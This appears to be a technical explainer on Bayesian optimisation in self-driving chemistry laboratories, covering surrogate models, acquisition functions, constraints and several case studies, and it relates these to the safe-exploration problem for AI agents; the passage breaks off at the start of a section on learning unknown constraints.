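# Bayesian optimisation in automated chemistry as a model for safe exploration by AI systems

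## How Bayesian optimisation chooses a trial, and what safe exploration asks of it

Bayesian optimisation finds good settings for a process when each test takes a lot of time or money. A computer fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts what untried settings would give, and proposes the next test based on the predictions and their uncertainty. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, trace the method back at least to work by Kushner in 1964, and report that one Google service built on it has handled more than 70 million tuning problems. Chemists use it to choose temperatures, solvents and catalysts. In a self-driving laboratory, an automated laboratory where an algorithm picks each experiment based on earlier results, the method can make these choices with very little human involvement.

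Safe exploration is a research problem in AI safety about how systems that learn by acting can avoid causing unacceptable harm while they are still learning.

A chemist who wants to know how a reaction behaves at 120 °C sooner or later has to run it at or near that temperature. Similarly, an AI agent (an AI system that acts through tools, software or machines as well as producing text) may have no way to find out what an unfamiliar command does except to run it. In some cases the knowledge gained doesn't justify the action, and a few actions do damage. Chemists have a worked-out procedure, Bayesian optimisation, for deciding which experiment to run next. How much of it would help an AI agent depends on how the procedure works.

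### From the first data to the last trial

Suppose a chemist can set the temperature, the reaction time and the amount of catalyst, and wants the highest yield, meaning the amount of product as a percentage of the most the starting materials could give. Yield is then the objective, the quantity to maximise. Each run of the reaction is a trial, an action taken at least partly to learn from its result.

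The search needs some results before it can predict anything. Chemists usually get them by spreading a few trials over the whole allowed range, most often with Latin hypercube sampling, as Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions*. This scheme cuts each variable's range into equal slices and puts one trial in each slice. Opinions on how many trials to run have changed. *Efficient Global Optimization* (Jones, Schonlau and Welch, 1998), which made Bayesian optimisation popular, used about ten per variable, or about forty for a reaction with four variables. Stenger and colleagues recommend the number of variables plus four, or eight for the same reaction.

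These opening trials are chosen before any model exists, using a design meant to reach the corners of the range. That is fine if the worst result there is a poor yield, but a bad way to begin if it is an explosion. Stenger and colleagues therefore make an exception for searches that need caution.

Next the computer fits a surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for the reaction that is quick to compute. For any untried setting, the surrogate predicts the yield and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A formula called the acquisition function combines the two numbers into a score, and the computer finds the setting with the highest score without any lab work. The chemist or the robot runs that setting and measures the yield, then the computer adds the result to the data, refits the model and starts the cycle again. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi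 and Otsuka, 2026) describes a case in which the loop adjusted two gas pressures, the amount of water vapour and the temperature for growing carbon nanotubes. An optical measurement during growth supplied the growth rate, and the search found fast-growing conditions within about 100 experiments.

Bayesian optimisation has no universal test of convergence, and according to Desimpel and colleagues most chemists stop when the budget or the material runs out, when the yield is good enough, or when several rounds bring no improvement. Jones, Schonlau and Welch used a formal rule, which was to stop when the expected gain from one more trial fell below 1% of the best value so far. On a standard test function with six variables, the rule ended the search after 84 evaluations with an error of 1.9%. Getting within 1% would have taken 121 evaluations. They gave two reasons why the rule stopped too early.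 It counts the gain from only one further trial, and the model's error bars can be slightly too narrow because the calculation treats parameters estimated from the data as exact. Stopping early added about a percentage point of error in their test, but narrow error bars are more serious when they are used to keep a reactor below its temperature limit.

### What the surrogate model predicts

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. Of the 110 studies on real machines that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only one used a different kind of model. A Gaussian process treats the unknown yields at all possible settings as random variables, and any finite group of them follows a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. It is defined by a prior mean and a kernel. The prior mean m(x) is the yield expected at setting x before any data come in. The kernel k(x, x′) gives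 the covariance between the yields at two settings, or how much a result at one reveals about the other.

Once there are data, the predicted mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x) at an untried setting x follow from two formulas:

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X) (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(X, x)

X stands for the settings already tried, y for their measured yields and m for the prior means at those settings. K is the table of covariances among the tried settings, k(x, X) is the row of covariances between the new setting x and the tried ones, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first formula adjusts the prior mean at x using the differences between measured and expected yields, with more weight on trials that resemble x. The second takes the prior variance at x and subtracts the uncertainty that the earlier trials have removed.

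An example with one variable, temperature, and one measurement shows the effect. Suppose the prior is a yield of 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The chemist runs the reaction at 80 °C and measures 68%, with a measurement error of about 2 points. The model uses a common kernel, the squared exponential, in which the covariance between two settings falls off as exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between them and l is the length scale, here 10 °C. The model now predicts 67.7 ± 2.0 at 80 °C and 64.5 ± 9.6 at 85 °C. At 110 °C, three length scales from the trial, it predicts 40.3 ± 20.0, which is almost the same as the prior because the trial gives little information about settings that far away.

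The measured yields y do not appear in the second formula, so as long as the kernel stays the same, the error bars depend on where the trials were, not on their results. A surprising result at 80 °C can widen the error bar at 85 °C only if the computer re-estimates the length scale or other kernel parameters. Most implementations do this, but the estimates can be poor with only a handful of data points.

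The kernel also encodes the method's main assumption, that similar settings give similar results. The squared exponential kernel assumes a very smooth response, while the Matérn kernels, another popular family, have a parameter that allows rougher ones. The assumption is often reasonable for temperature or concentration, but according to Wakabayashi and Otsuka it breaks down at phase boundaries, solubility limits and thresholds beyond which a material degrades. Near such an edge, a standard kernel can smooth over the jump and understate the uncertainty. If the solvent in the example started to decompose at 83 °C, the forecast for 85 °C would still be 64.5 ± 9.6. Many dangers in chemistry are thresholds of this sort, so the model is liable to be overconfident where that does the most harm.

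### Two ways to score a candidate

Practical acquisition functions choose the next setting to try by weighing both each setting's predicted yield and the uncertainty of that prediction. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) explains why neither is enough on its own. Always testing the most uncertain setting maps the whole range well, but it wastes trials on regions with no prospect of a high yield. Always testing the setting with the highest predicted yield tends to get stuck on a minor peak.

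Expected improvement is the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting every result that falls short as zero. If f is the best yield so far, and z = (μ − f)/σ, then

EI = (μ − f) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The upper confidence bound is simpler. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

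UCB = μ + κσ

The number κ sets how much credit a candidate gets for being uncertain.

Suppose that after several more trials the best yield is still 68%, and the chemist is considering three candidates. A is close to settings that have already done well. B is further from them. C is in a region with no trials nearby, so the model's prediction there reverts to its prior. The upper bound in the table uses κ = 2.

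| Candidate | Predicted yield (%) | Chance of beating 68% | Expected improvement (points) | Upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 ± 3 | 75% | 2.45 | 76 |
| B | 65 ± 12 | 40% | 3.44 | 89 |
| C | 40 ± 20 | 8% | 0.73 | 80 |

Both rules pick B, even though its predicted yield is below the current best and it will probably not beat that best. A would probably bring a small gain, but B could bring a large one.

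Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound both rank B above A and C, but they disagree on the order of A and C. Expected improvement ranks A higher because it weights each possible gain by its probability, and C has only an 8% chance of any gain. The upper confidence bound ranks C higher because it uses a single optimistic value and doesn't account for how unlikely C is to beat 68%.

The upper confidence bound selects A when κ is below about 0.56 and C when κ is above about 3.1. Srinivas and colleagues proved a guarantee for the rule. The simplest version sets κ² = 2 log(Nt²π²/6δ), where N is the number of candidates, t is the number of the trial and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 10%, κ is already about 4.4 at the first trial. C then scores 128 and B scores 118, so the rule selects C, the least-known candidate. A yield of 128% is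 impossible, but the normal curve has no limits, and it also gives C about a 2% chance of a yield below zero. Stenger and colleagues warn that values of κ from theory can produce too much exploration in practice, and most users fix κ at a constant.

C's score also depends on the prior mean, which no experiment has tested. C's predicted 40% is simply that prior mean, a number that somebody chose or that came from a default setting. If it had been 60%, C's upper bound at κ = 2 would be 100 instead of 80, and C would probably have been chosen next. Wakabayashi and Otsuka also report that a higher prior mean makes unexplored regions look more promising. Choosing the prior mean is a tuning detail when a bad trial only wastes an afternoon, but it would be a safety decision if C could wreck the equipment, and few people would recognise it as one.

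### Four kinds of bad trial

A low yield is the mildest way a trial can go wrong, because it still provides information. Four other kinds of problem need separate treatment.

An expensive trial yields useful information but uses up a scarce catalyst or a week of instrument time. A futile trial runs properly and returns a valid result, but one that anyone with the relevant knowledge could have predicted, as when the starting material never dissolves at the chosen temperature. A failed trial returns no usable value because, for example, the film peels off its support, the analysis breaks down or the control system aborts the run. A harmful trial damages something beyond the experiment, such as the equipment, the people nearby or the surroundings.

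A trial can be of more than one kind. A reaction that bursts its vessel is harmful and has also failed, because the yield can't be measured. Another might do harm, for example by giving off a toxic gas, yet return an excellent yield. This case is more awkward, because the excellent yield goes into the data and leads the optimiser back to the same region.

The chemist cannot tell from a forecast of 65 ± 12 which of these B might turn out to be, and the acquisition functions above have no input for that information. Expected improvement counts every result below the current best as zero, so it treats a yield of 60% and a wrecked reactor the same. If two trials have the same predicted yield, it always gives the less predictable one a higher score. Jones, Schonlau and Welch derived the rate at which the score rises with uncertainty, φ(z), which is always positive.

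The mathematical guarantee has the same gap. Srinivas and colleagues measure a search by its cumulative regret, which is the difference between the best possible yield and the yield obtained, summed over all trials. They prove that for several common kernels, with high probability, the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero as the search goes on. But a dreadful trial adds only one term to the sum, and enough good trials afterwards will average it away, even if it injured someone.

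The standard remedy is to add constraints. In constrained Bayesian optimisation, the final answer must meet the constraints, but earlier trials may break them. In safe Bayesian optimisation, every trial must meet them with high probability.

A trial that breaks a constraint is a violation, and whether violations are tolerable during the search depends on what the constraint is there to prevent. A few failed syntheses are normally acceptable because they help show where syntheses fail. Stenger and colleagues give a reactor that must never exceed a critical temperature as a case for safe Bayesian optimisation, and they also describe a compromise that allows a fixed number of violations during the search.

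When constraints are known in advance, Wakabayashi and Otsuka advise removing unsafe temperatures and impossible compositions from the range before the search begins, which needs no statistics. Constraints that only trials can reveal are harder to handle. For these, the computer usually fits a second surrogate that predicts the temperature or the chance of success instead of the yield. A constrained search can then multiply expected improvement by the probability that the candidate meets the constraint. A safe search such as the SafeOpt algorithm considers only the safe set, the settings whose error bars stay within the limit. It cannot begin with trials spread blindly across the range, so someone has to supply at least one safe starting setting. Desimpel and colleagues count hard constraints, frequent failures and abrupt changes among the conditions under which Bayesian optimisation may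 be a poor choice.

### The mop and the electrical outlet

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) includes safe exploration among five research problems about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper frames the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions to take. The aim is to keep exploratory actions from having "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration".

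Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that common exploration strategies make no attempt to avoid danger. Some occasionally pick an action at random. Others are optimistic, treating every untried action as good until experience shows otherwise. The upper confidence bound is an optimistic strategy, and Desimpel and colleagues describe it that way, so the criticism also applies to the standard tool in chemistry. A more sophisticated strategy could make things worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random.

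A little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which way of exploring is safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. A Gaussian process with a constant prior mean includes no such knowledge, so every region looks equally promising before the first trial. The chemist has to supply this knowledge through the prior, the kernel or the constraints.

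Engineers in 2016 mostly dealt with the danger by writing fixed rules. A robot helicopter, for example, would stop learning and climb if it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues agreed that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that it would work for an agent running a power grid. A person could approve each risky action, but the agent may act too often or too fast for anyone to keep up. The more promising approaches they listed included practising in simulation and letting an agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable. Their original description of the problem also included safe Bayesian optimisation, defined as a method that keeps separate functions for safety and performance and tries to satisfy constraints on the safety function with high probability.

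The 2016 wording weighs harm against the value of what the agent learns, so a sufficiently valuable lesson could justify some damage. Safe Bayesian optimisation instead sets a limit and an acceptable probability of crossing it, and makes no exception for a trial that might give a high yield. A limit is easier to check, but somebody has to decide in advance what to measure and how much is too much. For a reactor the measure may be temperature, but for a robot in an office it is hard to think of even ten numbers that would cover the mop, the outlet and everything else.

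The problem now applies to real systems as well as the imaginary cleaning robot, since AI agents run commands on working computers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats the problem, including the example of the mop and the outlet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three problems from the original list with real cases to look for aspects that the existing frameworks miss.

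It is unclear whether the chemist's method can help such agents. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes it as best suited to problems with fewer than 20 continuous variables, where one evaluation takes minutes or hours. An agent at a keyboard picks from an enormous set of possible commands, and two that differ by a single character can do completely different things, so a kernel is little help in predicting one command's result from another's. Stenger and colleagues explain that Bayesian optimisation needs only tens of trials, where general reinforcement learning may need millions, partly because it treats a whole run as one trial with one score at the end. An agent, however, makes a series of decisions, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next.

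Chemistry also has the advantage that a reaction normally stays inside a vessel. When it ends, it leaves a sample that an instrument can measure, and the chemist cleans the glassware so that the next trial starts from the same place as the last. An AI agent, by contrast, cannot take back an email it has sent, a file it deletes may have no copy, and the harm may show up weeks later where nobody is measuring. Applying the method to AI agents therefore requires knowing which parts depend on the vessel and which would still work without it.

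## Finding good reaction conditions with few experiments

When Bayesian optimisation is used to search for good reaction conditions, a bad trial usually wastes only a few milligrams of material and a day of heating. This use therefore shows how many experiments the method saves when safety is a minor concern.

### Fifty chemists against the optimiser

Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*, tested an optimiser on a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two ring-shaped molecules. The reaction is a step in making a drug candidate from Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose chemists ran the study with Princeton University. Each run used one of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and change how it behaves), 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations, and the team ran all 1,728 combinations. Most gave little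 or no product, while the best three gave essentially the full theoretical yield.

Because the yield of every combination had already been measured, the researchers could replay the search as often as they liked. They built an online game in which players chose five experiments per round and then saw the real yields. Each player had at most 20 rounds, or 100 experiments, about 6% of the combinations. Players could use what they already knew but not books, websites or help from other players, although nobody checked whether they talked to each other. The fifty players were engineers and chemists at the company, and students, postdoctoral researchers and professors at four universities.

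The optimiser also chose five experiments per round, but its first five were random. It used a Gaussian process and expected improvement, with settings that Shields and colleagues had tuned on six other palladium reactions. They ran it from 50 random starts.

In the first round, the chemists' best yield was on average about 15 points higher than the optimiser's. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally, gave a p-value of 0.0035. Within three rounds the optimiser's average had overtaken the chemists', and after the fifth round its lead was statistically significant. Every run of the optimiser reached the best possible yield, typically within 50 experiments, while only 28 of the 50 chemists came within 1% of it.

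Most players stopped before their 100 experiments ran out, often because they believed they had found the best conditions, which makes the averages hard to compare. Shields and colleagues therefore compared the results under two extreme assumptions. The optimiser was clearly ahead after the fifth round if players who stopped would never have improved, but there was no significant difference if each of them would have reached 100% in the very next round. The true difference lies between these extremes, so part of the chemists' shortfall may come from stopping too soon rather than from choosing worse experiments. Habit may also have contributed, since the three best conditions all used an unusual ligand called CgMe-PPh, and Shields and colleagues suspected that chemists favoured ligands they knew from related reactions.

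### What the referees doubted

*Nature* published the referees' reports on the study, with the replies, as a *Peer Review File*. One referee recommended acceptance, while the other listed 33 major issues and advised against publication. A central complaint was that the test problems were too easy. They all involved palladium and had between 792 and 3,696 combinations, and a laboratory that can run every combination does not need an optimiser.

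Shields and colleagues replied that they needed complete data to measure average and worst-case performance. They also added two searches in seven-variable spaces too large to test in full. The first was a Mitsunobu reaction, which here attached a carbon group to a nitrogen atom, with 180,000 possible combinations. The optimiser found conditions that gave a 99% yield, compared with 60% from the company's usual recipe. The second was a deoxyfluorination, which replaces an alcohol group with fluorine, with 312,500 combinations. The optimiser raised the yield from 36% under the laboratory's published conditions to 69%. Each search tried only about 0.02% of the combinations. But the comparisons were with standard recipes, and nobody gave a chemist the same number of experiments to improve on them. The gains show that searching was worthwhile, but they are weak evidence that Bayesian optimisation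 was needed to achieve them.

The same referee objected that the players and the optimiser had started from different experiments. Shields and colleagues reran the optimiser from the players' first choices, and the average result differed significantly only in rounds 1, 8 and 9. A good starting point chosen by an expert made little difference to the final result.

The referee pointed out that for three of the development reactions, randomly chosen conditions gave a yield above 70% about every second or third time. Random search is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because fifty random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of conditions. The replies compare three methods in simulated searches on the six development reactions. In the table, the shortfall is the gap between the best yield a search found and the best available, and each range covers the six reactions.

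| Method | Average shortfall (points) | Shortfall in the worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 0–2 | 0–5 |
| Always taking the highest predictions | 1–5 | 5–18 |
| Random search | 3–9 | 8–17 |

The optimiser's advantage is modest when a chemist just wants a decent yield, but much larger when the chemist needs the best yield. In the palladium game, 50 random draws would include one of the three best conditions only about 8% of the time.

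The method in the middle row used a different surrogate model, a random forest, and did not favour trials whose results were uncertain. On average, its yield was only a few percentage points lower. That could be a worthwhile trade-off for safe exploration where the unknown is dangerous, although a wrong prediction can still lead such a search to a harmful trial.

### Choosing several trials at once

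A laboratory with room for five vials can save days by filling them all at once instead of waiting for each result before choosing the next experiment. But working in batches uses more experiments, because the later choices in each batch are made with less information. For example, a search that runs one trial at a time chooses its seventh experiment using six results, while a search in batches of five has only the first five.

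Taking the five highest-scoring settings could fill a batch with near-copies of one experiment, because neighbouring settings have similar scores. To avoid this, Shields and colleagues used a method called the Kriging believer. The computer picks the best candidate, adds its predicted result to the data as if it had been measured, refits the model and picks again.

In the earlier example, candidates A, B and C had expected improvements of 2.45, 3.44 and 0.73 points. B goes into the batch first, and the computer enters B's predicted yield of 65% as if the chemist had measured it. This shrinks the error bar at B, so the expected improvement from repeating B is now close to zero. If A and C are different enough from B to keep their expected improvements, A goes in second.

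This trick would be dangerous in a safe search. An invented result narrows the error bars around B just as a real one would, which can make B's neighbours look safe when nobody has tested them. Only real measurements should enlarge the safe set. Batches also delay warnings. A chemist who runs one vial at a time can stop if one foams over, but the reactions on a full plate are all under way before anyone sees a result.

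### Ninety-six reactions at a time

Most earlier studies had used batches of at most sixteen reactions. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes Minerva, a system from the drug company Roche and the Swiss university EPFL that fills plates of 96 small wells. Minerva optimises both yield and selectivity, meaning how little of the material ends up as by-products. One popular formula for two objectives needs computing time that grows exponentially with batch size, so Minerva uses another whose computing time grows much more slowly. Each plate could have only two temperatures, so the computer first chose the temperatures and then the reactions to run at them.

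Sin and colleagues tested Minerva on a Suzuki reaction, a common way of joining two carbon frameworks, with nickel in place of palladium. Nickel costs about 3,000 times less per mole, but it is harder to work with. The possible conditions included 50 ligands, 4 nickel compounds, 4 bases, 10 solvents, 3 co-solvents and 5 temperatures, which made 120,000 combinations. Removing those that would heat a solvent above its boiling point left 88,000.

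Chemists first designed two plates themselves, using the results of the first to plan the second. The plates covered 96 different reactions, each run twice, and the best yield was about 5%. Minerva's first plate reached 51%. The computer filled that plate without a surrogate model, using Sobol sampling, which spreads points evenly over a range. Nearly two-thirds of the eventual gain therefore came from spreading the trials widely.

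The model-guided plates improved on this until progress stalled at the fourth. Sin and colleagues then chose only the conditions with the highest predicted values, and the fifth plate brought the yield to 76%, with selectivity up to 92%. They also ran the more exploratory plate that the original formula proposed for that round, and it did worse. The campaign took 576 reactions, about 0.65% of the candidate conditions.

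The chemists' plates left out the nickel compound that turned out to work best. This only partly explains their poor results, because Minerva got yields above 40% with the compounds they did use by combining them with other ingredients. The comparison covers only one reaction and one pair of plates, and another team of chemists might have tested a more varied set of conditions.

Two drug syntheses followed. One was another nickel reaction with the same menu of conditions. Its second plate tried lower temperatures, and no well gave more than 12%. The third plate returned to higher temperatures and passed 95%. The detour took 96 tiny reactions and about a week, which is little effort for ruling out a whole region.

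The other synthesis used palladium and had 39,600 possible combinations of conditions. Four weeks of work led to a process that cut a troublesome impurity from 3.8% to below 0.5% at gram scale. Developing the earlier process had taken six months, but the comparison is uneven because the chemists who chose the conditions to search already knew that process and its problems.

### Would a simpler search do?

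Some researchers question whether Bayesian optimisation deserves its popularity. Sahinidis (2026), in *Data-driven Optimization*, reports a benchmark of 42 algorithms on 502 test problems. Within 2,500 evaluations, Bayesian optimisation solved about 9% of the problems, while a new algorithm that partitions the search range solved 81%.

The gap is large, but much of the benchmark is unlike reaction chemistry. Some problems had 300 variables, while Frazier's tutorial recommends Bayesian optimisation for fewer than 20. The figure of 2,500 evaluations is also 25 times what a player had in the palladium game. Sahinidis replies, in effect, that real laboratories also have tight budgets, dozens of variables and hard physical constraints, and that Bayesian optimisation struggles with these.

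An algorithm's ranking on one set of problems is evidently a poor guide to its ranking on another. SNOBFIT, an older algorithm, did well in the benchmark that Sahinidis reports. But Desimpel and colleagues describe a comparison on two chemical reactions in which Bayesian optimisation came first and SNOBFIT was at best slightly better than random search.

*Swarm Intelligence for Chemical Reaction Optimisation* (Schlama, Sin and colleagues, 2025), from the Minerva group itself, is a more direct challenge. It treats each reaction in a batch as a particle moving through the space of conditions. Each particle is drawn towards the best conditions it has found and the best that any particle has found. This version adds a third pull, towards conditions that a machine-learning model recommends, so it still relies partly on a surrogate.

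In simulations of one palladium reaction, the swarm did better than Bayesian optimisation with batches of 96, equally well with batches of 48 and worse with batches of 24. On the nickel reaction, it did worse at first but equally well after tuning. On a third reaction, even a plain swarm with no model matched Bayesian optimisation with batches of 96. Schlama and colleagues found that swarms did best on "rough" reactions, where a small change in conditions can greatly change the yield and a Gaussian process's smoothness assumption is weakest.

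They also compared the two methods once in the laboratory. The swarm reached 94% on the second plate, against 84% for Bayesian optimisation, but by the third plate the scores were 95% and 94%. The swarm had also covered 60% of the space of conditions, against 29% for Bayesian optimisation. Wide coverage is harmless on a plate of tiny wells, but it would be a drawback if experiments in unfamiliar regions could do damage.

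In these studies, switching algorithms usually changed the result by a few points or reduced the number of plates needed by one. But in the nickel campaign, spreading the first plate evenly over a good set of candidate conditions added 46 points.

### Putting a price on a trial

Expected improvement treats every trial as equally expensive, which is rarely true. A simple correction is to divide it by the cost c(x) of running the trial at setting x:

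score(x) = EI(x) / c(x)

Suppose A costs €20, B needs a scarce ligand and costs €50, and C costs €10.

| Candidate | Expected improvement (points) | Cost (€) | Improvement per €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.45 | 20 | 1.23 |
| B | 3.44 | 50 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.73 | 10 | 0.73 |

B would be the next experiment if cost were ignored, but A scores highest after dividing by cost. If C cost only €5, its score would rise to 1.46 and it would be chosen despite its small chance of success. Dividing by cost therefore favours cheap experiments that are unlikely to succeed, which can be a problem when the number of trials is limited as well as the money. In one of their simulations, Sin and colleagues instead made the cost of the reaction a second objective alongside yield.

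Adding expected damage to an experiment's cost lowers its score but does not rule it out. If B has a 1% chance of cracking a €5,000 reactor, the expected damage is €50, so B's total cost doubles to €100 and its score halves. Somebody has to estimate the 1%, because the yield model cannot. B would still rank ahead of A if its expected improvement exceeded 12.25 points, even though the risk to the reactor would be the same. That is acceptable for glassware that the laboratory is willing to replace, but the risk of injury should be handled with a constraint.

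### What people settled before the search began

In all these studies, people had done much of the work before the computer chose anything, using chemical knowledge to write a finite list of conditions. Shields and colleagues, for example, left out a class of ligands because of what chemists already understood about the reaction. They acknowledged that such judgements can exclude something essential, but expected that the search would then stall at a mediocre yield, a sign that the list needs widening. There is no similarly harmless warning when someone forgets to exclude a hazard.

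Minerva can also exclude dangerous mixtures from its menu. A chemist writes a rule, and the computer deletes every matching combination before the first plate, so the acquisition function never scores it. Sin and colleagues give the example of sodium hydride with the solvent DMSO, a pair that can decompose explosively. However, they report no case in which a rule removed a dangerous pair. In the nickel campaigns, the only deletions they report are based on boiling points. In the palladium campaign, no rule removed anything, because the menu contained all 39,600 possible combinations of 80 ligands, 3 palladium compounds, 11 bases and 15 solvents. Such a filter also covers only hazards that somebody already knows about, unlike methods that learn from failed trials which conditions to avoid.

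Each well in the palladium dataset held about 4 milligrams of the main starting material in less than a millilitre of solvent. The wells stayed sealed for 24 hours in a glovebox, a closed chamber that keeps out air. The chemists then cooled and opened them and measured the yield by liquid chromatography, which separates the mixture and shows how much product it contains. Minerva's yields were rougher because Sin and colleagues did not correct for how strongly each compound registers on the detector. They were still accurate enough to rank the reactions, and the optimiser needed only one or two numbers per well.

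Chemists could also give the model descriptions of the candidate ingredients. For Minerva, Sin and colleagues condensed 190 calculated properties of each ligand into 37 numbers, so that the model could use similarities between ligands. When Shields and colleagues replaced detailed descriptions with bare labels, average results on the six development reactions hardly changed, although the worst runs were somewhat worse. With a short list of options, labels alone let the model treat two reactions as similar if they share most of their ingredients.

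Predicting yields is harder for options outside the original search space. Shields and colleagues trained models on all 1,728 palladium results, a complete dataset for 12 ligands, and used them to predict yields for two new ligands. The best model did well on one of them. For the other, every model did poorly, mostly by overestimating yields, although the best conditions still ranked near the top.

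An AI agent can easily take into account the resources each trial uses, since its operator usually knows roughly how much computing time, money or human review a trial will need. The agent could probably also match the chemists' efficiency when it chooses among a few thousand listed configurations of a program and a test scores each one it tries. This is harder for an agent that can type any command, because it has no such list to choose from.

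## Experiments that fail, are pointless or are forbidden

Chemists can rule out forbidden and pointless experiments in advance, but they usually have to run an experiment to find out whether it will fail. It is risky for AI systems to learn from failures in this way where a single failure can do serious damage.

### Rules written before the search

In chemistry, the values one variable can take often depend on another. Water boils at 100 °C and the solvent tetrahydrofuran at 66 °C, so the highest usable temperature depends on the solvent. Most optimisation software assumes instead that any combination of values is possible. In *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) adapted their optimiser, Gryffin, to handle known constraints like these. The chemist writes a short function that takes a proposed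 experiment and returns whether it is allowed. The constraints may come from physics, the equipment, safety or the chemist's preference.

Gryffin applies the rules while it searches for the highest acquisition score. It draws settings at random and discards the forbidden ones until it has enough to start from. It then improves each setting in small steps, stopping if a step would break a rule. Another version uses a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates good settings and moves any forbidden offspring back to the boundary of the allowed region. Neither version proposes forbidden experiments or requires anyone to estimate a probability of danger.

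One test was a simulated synthesis based on buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of 60 carbon atoms. A reagent called sultine attaches one, two or three groups to it. Products with one or two groups are useful in organic solar cells, while those with three make the cells less efficient. The goal was to get at least 90% of the useful products and then to spend as little as possible on reagents. The computer could vary the temperature and the flow rates of the two ingredients, each up to 200 microlitres a minute. Neither flow could be more than twice the other, and the total had to stay between 10 and 310 microlitres a minute. These rules exclude about 60% of the possible pairs of flow rates.

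Gryffin stayed within every limit and found cheaper recipes sooner than the other methods that Hickman and colleagues compared, though all of them reached high yields quickly. Another Bayesian optimiser, GPyOpt, did no better on average than random search, so the choice of optimiser still mattered with the limits in place. The reactor was simulated by a neural network trained on data from a real one, and its flow rates always matched the computer's settings exactly, whereas real pumps drift.

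Drift matters because good results are often close to a limit. Tian and colleagues observe in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Physical Constraints* that the best design typically lies on the boundary between designs that work and designs that don't. Gryffin also tended to place trials along the edge of the allowed region when better results lay beyond it. A safety limit therefore needs a margin, since the search may spend much of its time close to the limit.

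In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) insist on written rules for reagents that are known to explode together, because they do not want to find the safety boundary through "trial and error explosions of our laboratory". Written rules can also be used to check an AI agent's commands, provided that someone can write the rule in terms of the command itself. Checking "never heat tetrahydrofuran above 66 °C" requires only the settings of the experiment, whereas "never delete a file that somebody needs" depends on facts that the command doesn't contain.

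### Conditions that could not win

Chemists often care about more than yield. In a flow reactor, where the mixture passes continuously through a tube, they may want the most product per hour. Only the yield in that calculation is unknown before the experiment. Senthil Vel, Spils and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive boundary constraint in Bayesian optimization*, use this to identify futile trials. They calculate the objective assuming a yield of 100%, and the computer drops the conditions if the calculated value is below the best result so far.

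Senthil Vel, Spils and colleagues work through an example in which the mixture spends between 1 and 10 minutes in a 5-millilitre reactor. With the smallest permitted amounts of the second reagent and the catalyst, a full reactor can make at most 0.246 grams of product. The highest possible output is therefore

maximum output (grams per hour) = 0.246 × 60 / τ ≈ 14.8 / τ

where τ is the time in the reactor in minutes. At first this excludes nothing. But once some trial has produced 5 grams per hour, any time above 3.0 minutes is pointless, and at 10 grams per hour the limit falls to 1.5 minutes. The boundary tightens as the search succeeds, and the computer can check it before running anything, so it counts as a known constraint.

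The team also tried the method on a real reaction, which attached a benzene ring to the antidepressant fluoxetine. The objective was the amount of product per hour for each euro spent on reagents. An ordinary search and an adaptive one started from the same 12 experiments, and each then chose eight more. Four of the ordinary search's eight were futile. One of them ran for four and a half hours and gave a 96% yield, but scored 40. Even a perfect yield would have scored only 42, and the best score was already 69.

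The adaptive search ran no futile trials and reached a best score of 883, against 745 for the ordinary search. Each search was run only once, so some of the 18% difference may be luck. The benefit was smaller in one of the team's simulations, where only one variable entered the calculation and there were fewer futile trials to avoid. *Autonomous Flow Reaction Optimization Guided by NMR Spectroscopy and Advanced Bayesian Optimization* (2026), from the same group, describes the method's use in an autonomous reactor. It led more directly to the conditions the chemists wanted than a search for a range of trade-offs did, though that search found more varied solutions.

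Skipping a futile trial avoids whatever risk it carried, but loses a little information about yields that the model could have used. A falsely high reading would do more harm, because it would raise the threshold and exclude good conditions. Senthil Vel and colleagues allow for a 5% error in the yield, which covers ordinary noise but not a badly wrong measurement. An AI agent could use the same test wherever it can calculate an upper limit on what an action might achieve, but few of its tasks will have a limit as firm as a 100% yield.

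### Learning where experiments fail

Nobody can write a rule in advance for a molecule that unexpectedly fails to form. Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025) study such unknown constraints in *Anubis*. Each trial either returns a measurement or reveals only that it failed.

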